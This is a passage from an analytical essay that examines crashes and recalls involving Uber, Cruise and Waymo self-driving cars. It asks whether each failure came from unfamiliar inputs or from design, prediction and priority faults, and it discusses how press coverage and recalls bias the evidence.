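| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
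| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

To detect that an object is moving, software has to compare at least two of the object's positions. Uber's software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so after each change it treated Herzberg as if she were standing still. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software also used a typical goal for that type of object to predict its path. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, but Herzberg was walking across it.

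The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The National Transportation Safety Board attributes both the wrong classification and the wrong predicted path to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. That explains the wrong path better, because the board doesn't explain why a person's distance from a crosswalk should affect whether the software recognises them as a person.

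The car had enough room to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from that speed. The recorded speeds and distances put the car roughly 108 metres away when it first detected Herzberg and 48 metres away when it first classified her as a bicycle. It had about 22 metres left when it identified an emergency.

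Even then it didn't brake hard. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake suddenly, so the software waited a second for the operator to act or for the hazard to disappear. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and the engineers had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

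The operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. The investigators named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. They judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They expected a system under development to have failures like this one, and blamed Uber for not guarding against them.

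Critics would expect these changing classifications from a system that had seen too few people pushing bicycles at night, although nobody outside Uber can check how many it had seen. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so the street itself was familiar. But the wrong classifications alone need not have caused a death. Something was crossing the road at walking pace, and software that kept a record of its positions could have braked without identifying it.

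Uber later changed the software to keep that record when a classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because Uber's engineers already knew which case the new version had to handle.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber turned it off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the expected impact, avoiding her in 17 variations and slowing the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. This suggests that prompt, hard braking could have saved her even if it began only at about the time Uber's software recognised the emergency. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it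 doesn't show that Volvo's system would have recognised her in the dark.

### Two Cruise crashes

In March 2023, a Cruise car crashed after misjudging where an articulated bus ended. Missy Cummings uses the crash as an example, and it fits the interpolation reading fairly well. But articulated buses run through San Francisco every day, so the vehicle was not unusual, and the car's designers had also built a system that let an estimate overrule correct laser measurements.

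In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and that it was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

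This case supports the critics better than the death in Tempe does. Very few drivers ever face such a sequence of events, and the software responded as if it were a more ordinary collision. A person who had just hit a pedestrian would almost certainly have kept the car still and got out to look, even with no experience of a similar crash. But engineers had chosen to make the car pull over, and they could have programmed it to stay still whenever it might have hit a person.

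### School buses

Most of the recent evidence comes from recalls. When a company finds a safety defect in its vehicles, it files a report with the regulator, NHTSA, giving its own account of the defect and the remedy, which for a robotaxi is usually new software.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) includes Waymo's account of a fault in how its cars responded to school buses. Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some set off again too early. Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of certain vehicles, including school buses, and the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus and needing to move.

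That feature was not new, but the mistake appeared only with an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Unfamiliar buses can't explain that timing. The cars that made the mistake had also noticed the bus, since they were yielding to it. The fault lay in predicting what the bus would do and in weighing one duty against another. Waymo doesn't disclose whether the new prediction method was a trained network, so the fault could still lie in something the system had learned.

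Waymo's cars continued to commit school bus violations after the company's fix. Austin's school district counted 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo had told it about a software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

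NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. If the software handles buses with many solutions, each reliable only in certain situations, as the patchwork hypothesis suggests, fixing one might leave others faulty. It is also possible that Waymo's engineers missed a second, ordinary bug.

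### Closed lanes and a police roadblock

The record on freeway construction is more mixed. On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says these seven cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

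The "and/or" leaves open whether the fault lay in perception or planning, which is the most useful question for this comparison. A car has a perception problem if it doesn't recognise a row of cones as a closure, and a planning problem if it recognises the closure but moves into it to avoid something else. One passenger told CBS News in May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that there had been signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car had sped up. This account is evidence of the error, but it can't show which problem caused it.

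Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June for a software update meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere. It filed another recall on 19 November, without a finished software fix.

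The California ban also followed an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo tried to pass police conducting a "traffic break". During a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so that workers can clear the road ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting his first traffic break after moving to California. He was confused, but when he saw police cars swerving with their lights on, he slowed down and stayed behind them. Critics say pattern matchers lack this kind of ability. Yet Hogan also writes that anyone who drives on California's freeways long enough will meet a traffic break. Waymo's cars may well have encountered them before, and the times they responded correctly wouldn't have attracted attention.

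### Floods, hand signals and fireworks

Another recall in 2026 concerned flooded roads. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on 20 April an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that might cause a car on faster roads to "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane it may be unable to cross. The system had recognised the flooding at least well enough to slow the car. Waymo's immediate response was to restrict where its cars drove in bad weather.

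The second recall filed in November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source, gives more detail. In that account, the car stopped at the officer's signal. Once passing traffic hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

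The car correctly interpreted a human gesture, which many critics would have expected to be the hard part, but it stopped following the instruction after it lost sight of the person who had given it. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded its earlier observations of Herzberg. A system can have this weakness whether or not it has learned from data, and engineers can reduce it by giving the system a better memory.

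Much less is known about the disruption during San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. CBS News lists it among Waymo's software troubles, along with cars that shut down during a power outage, but gives no cause for either. The smoke, crowds or street closures that come with fireworks might have caused the software to make mistakes, or the cars might have been stuck in the same traffic as other vehicles.

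### "Not rare or extreme"

Four days after the fireworks, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about how the vehicles behave around police, firefighters and ambulances. His letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes a clear pattern over several months in which cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked emergency vehicles, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and told companies to fix the problem immediately.

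The letter names no company and gives no number of incidents, so readers can't use it to estimate how often cars make these mistakes. But NHTSA had little reason to exaggerate them, since the press release it issued with the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, also promotes its efforts to remove rules that hold the industry back.

Simple arithmetic supports Morrison's point about rarity. Suppose a driver who covers 10,000 miles a year passes one emergency scene a year. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would pass about 400 a week. An event that is rare for one driver can therefore be routine for a fleet, whose developers have many chances to record it and train on it.

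Failures on the road can therefore support different conclusions. If a car fails at a new kind of event, its training may have included nothing similar enough to help, as the critics' claim predicts. If it fails at an event that its fleet meets every day, a shortage of examples is a poor explanation. The developers may have set the wrong priorities, introduced a fault in an update or made poor use of the examples they had. Failures at common events may be worse for public safety, because those events keep happening, but they don't show that the system fails because an input is new.

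Variety among emergency scenes can't by itself explain the failures. One scene has a fire engine across two lanes, while another has an officer waving cars onto the pavement, but ordinary intersections vary too, and Waymo's cars cross those all day with few crashes. A critic who blames the differences between scenes would have to say which ones matter. The software may have learned a shortcut, such as recognising lane closures by a cue that some closures lack, but the recall reports don't identify one.

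Freeway closures are harder to classify. They are common, but Waymo began its freeway service only in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), so its software may have had much less experience with cones at 65 miles per hour than with cones on city streets. If lack of experience was the main cause, the incidents should have become less frequent per mile as the fleet drove more on freeways. Eleven incidents in 40 days, after a recall meant to prevent them, make this explanation less convincing, but nobody can test it properly without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

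The table applies the three questions to each case. "Not disclosed" means that the published accounts don't contain the answer.

| Case | Was it unlike the training data? | What failed? | Would the claim have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Not disclosed; people often cross away from crosswalks, but few push a bicycle at night | Classification, prediction and the braking rules | Partly: the changing classifications, but not the discarded positions |
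| Cruise, articulated bus | Not disclosed; a common vehicle in the city | The estimate of where the bus ended | Yes, if training included few such buses |
| Cruise, dragging | Almost certainly | Interpretation of the collision, then the programmed response | Yes |
| Waymo, school buses | Probably not | Prediction and priorities; causes of later incidents not disclosed | No |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramp closures | Not disclosed; common on the road | Recognition of the signs | Only if training included few closures |
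| Waymo, Bay Area closed lanes | Not disclosed; common on the road | Recognition, priorities or both | Cannot tell |
| Waymo, police traffic break | Not disclosed; uncommon for one driver | Not disclosed | Yes, if the manoeuvre was new to the system |
| Waymo, flooded road | Not disclosed; uncommon in most places | The response after detecting water | Partly: trouble in floods, but not after detecting the water |
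| Waymo, hand signals | Not disclosed; uncommon for one driver | Remembering the instruction | No, as the car had understood the signal |
| Waymo, fireworks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Cannot tell |

In the school bus, flooded road and hand signal cases, the car recognised what mattered and then did the wrong thing. Critics who use the phrase "pattern matching" mostly mean recognition. They could extend the claim to planning, since a planner that learns from examples can also face choices it was never trained to make. But they would then need evidence that the choice was new to the system, and waiting behind a stopped school bus is unlikely to have been new.

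### From single cases to rates

One case is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and a good investigation can show how it happened. Recorded data from the crash in Tempe showed that a car could track something for more than five seconds and still fail to predict that it was crossing the road, which an engineer might have assumed was impossible. Other companies could then look for the same flaw in their own software. The data don't show how often Uber's cars misclassified pedestrians, because investigators examined the crash and not the thousands of people the cars passed safely.

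Selective press coverage also distorts the evidence. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars meets 10,000 ordinary situations and 100 strange ones, and makes a mistake in 1% of each. It makes 100 ordinary mistakes and one strange one. If the press reports half of all strange mistakes but only one in 200 ordinary mistakes, it will publish, on average, equal numbers of stories about the two kinds. Because strange situations are much rarer, a reader would conclude that the cars handle them much worse, although the error rate is the same.

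Most incidents in Uber's records were ordinary. Before the death in Tempe, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. Only one, a collision with a bent post that stuck out into the lane, sounds like the failures on unfamiliar inputs that critics describe.

Video and news coverage also affect which cases become known. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that footage of the Waymo trying to pass the police spread widely on social media. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after a media report of a single incident. When a car stops correctly for an unfamiliar hand signal, nobody has a reason to report it.

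Recalls may bias the evidence in the opposite direction, toward common events. Regulators look for repeated mistakes, which are much more likely with common events, so a strange failure that happens once may never lead to a recall. The number of common events in the table is therefore poor evidence that new ones cause little trouble.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of times the cars faced the situation as well as the number of times they failed. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the recalled behaviour. That would be a citation rate of 0.6% if the cars had encountered 2,000 stopped buses, but 0.006% if they had encountered 200,000. Either figure would understate the error rate, because the first known mistake did not lead to a citation.

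The figure would also need to be compared with the rate for human drivers, who illegally pass school buses too. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives neither the human rate nor Waymo's.
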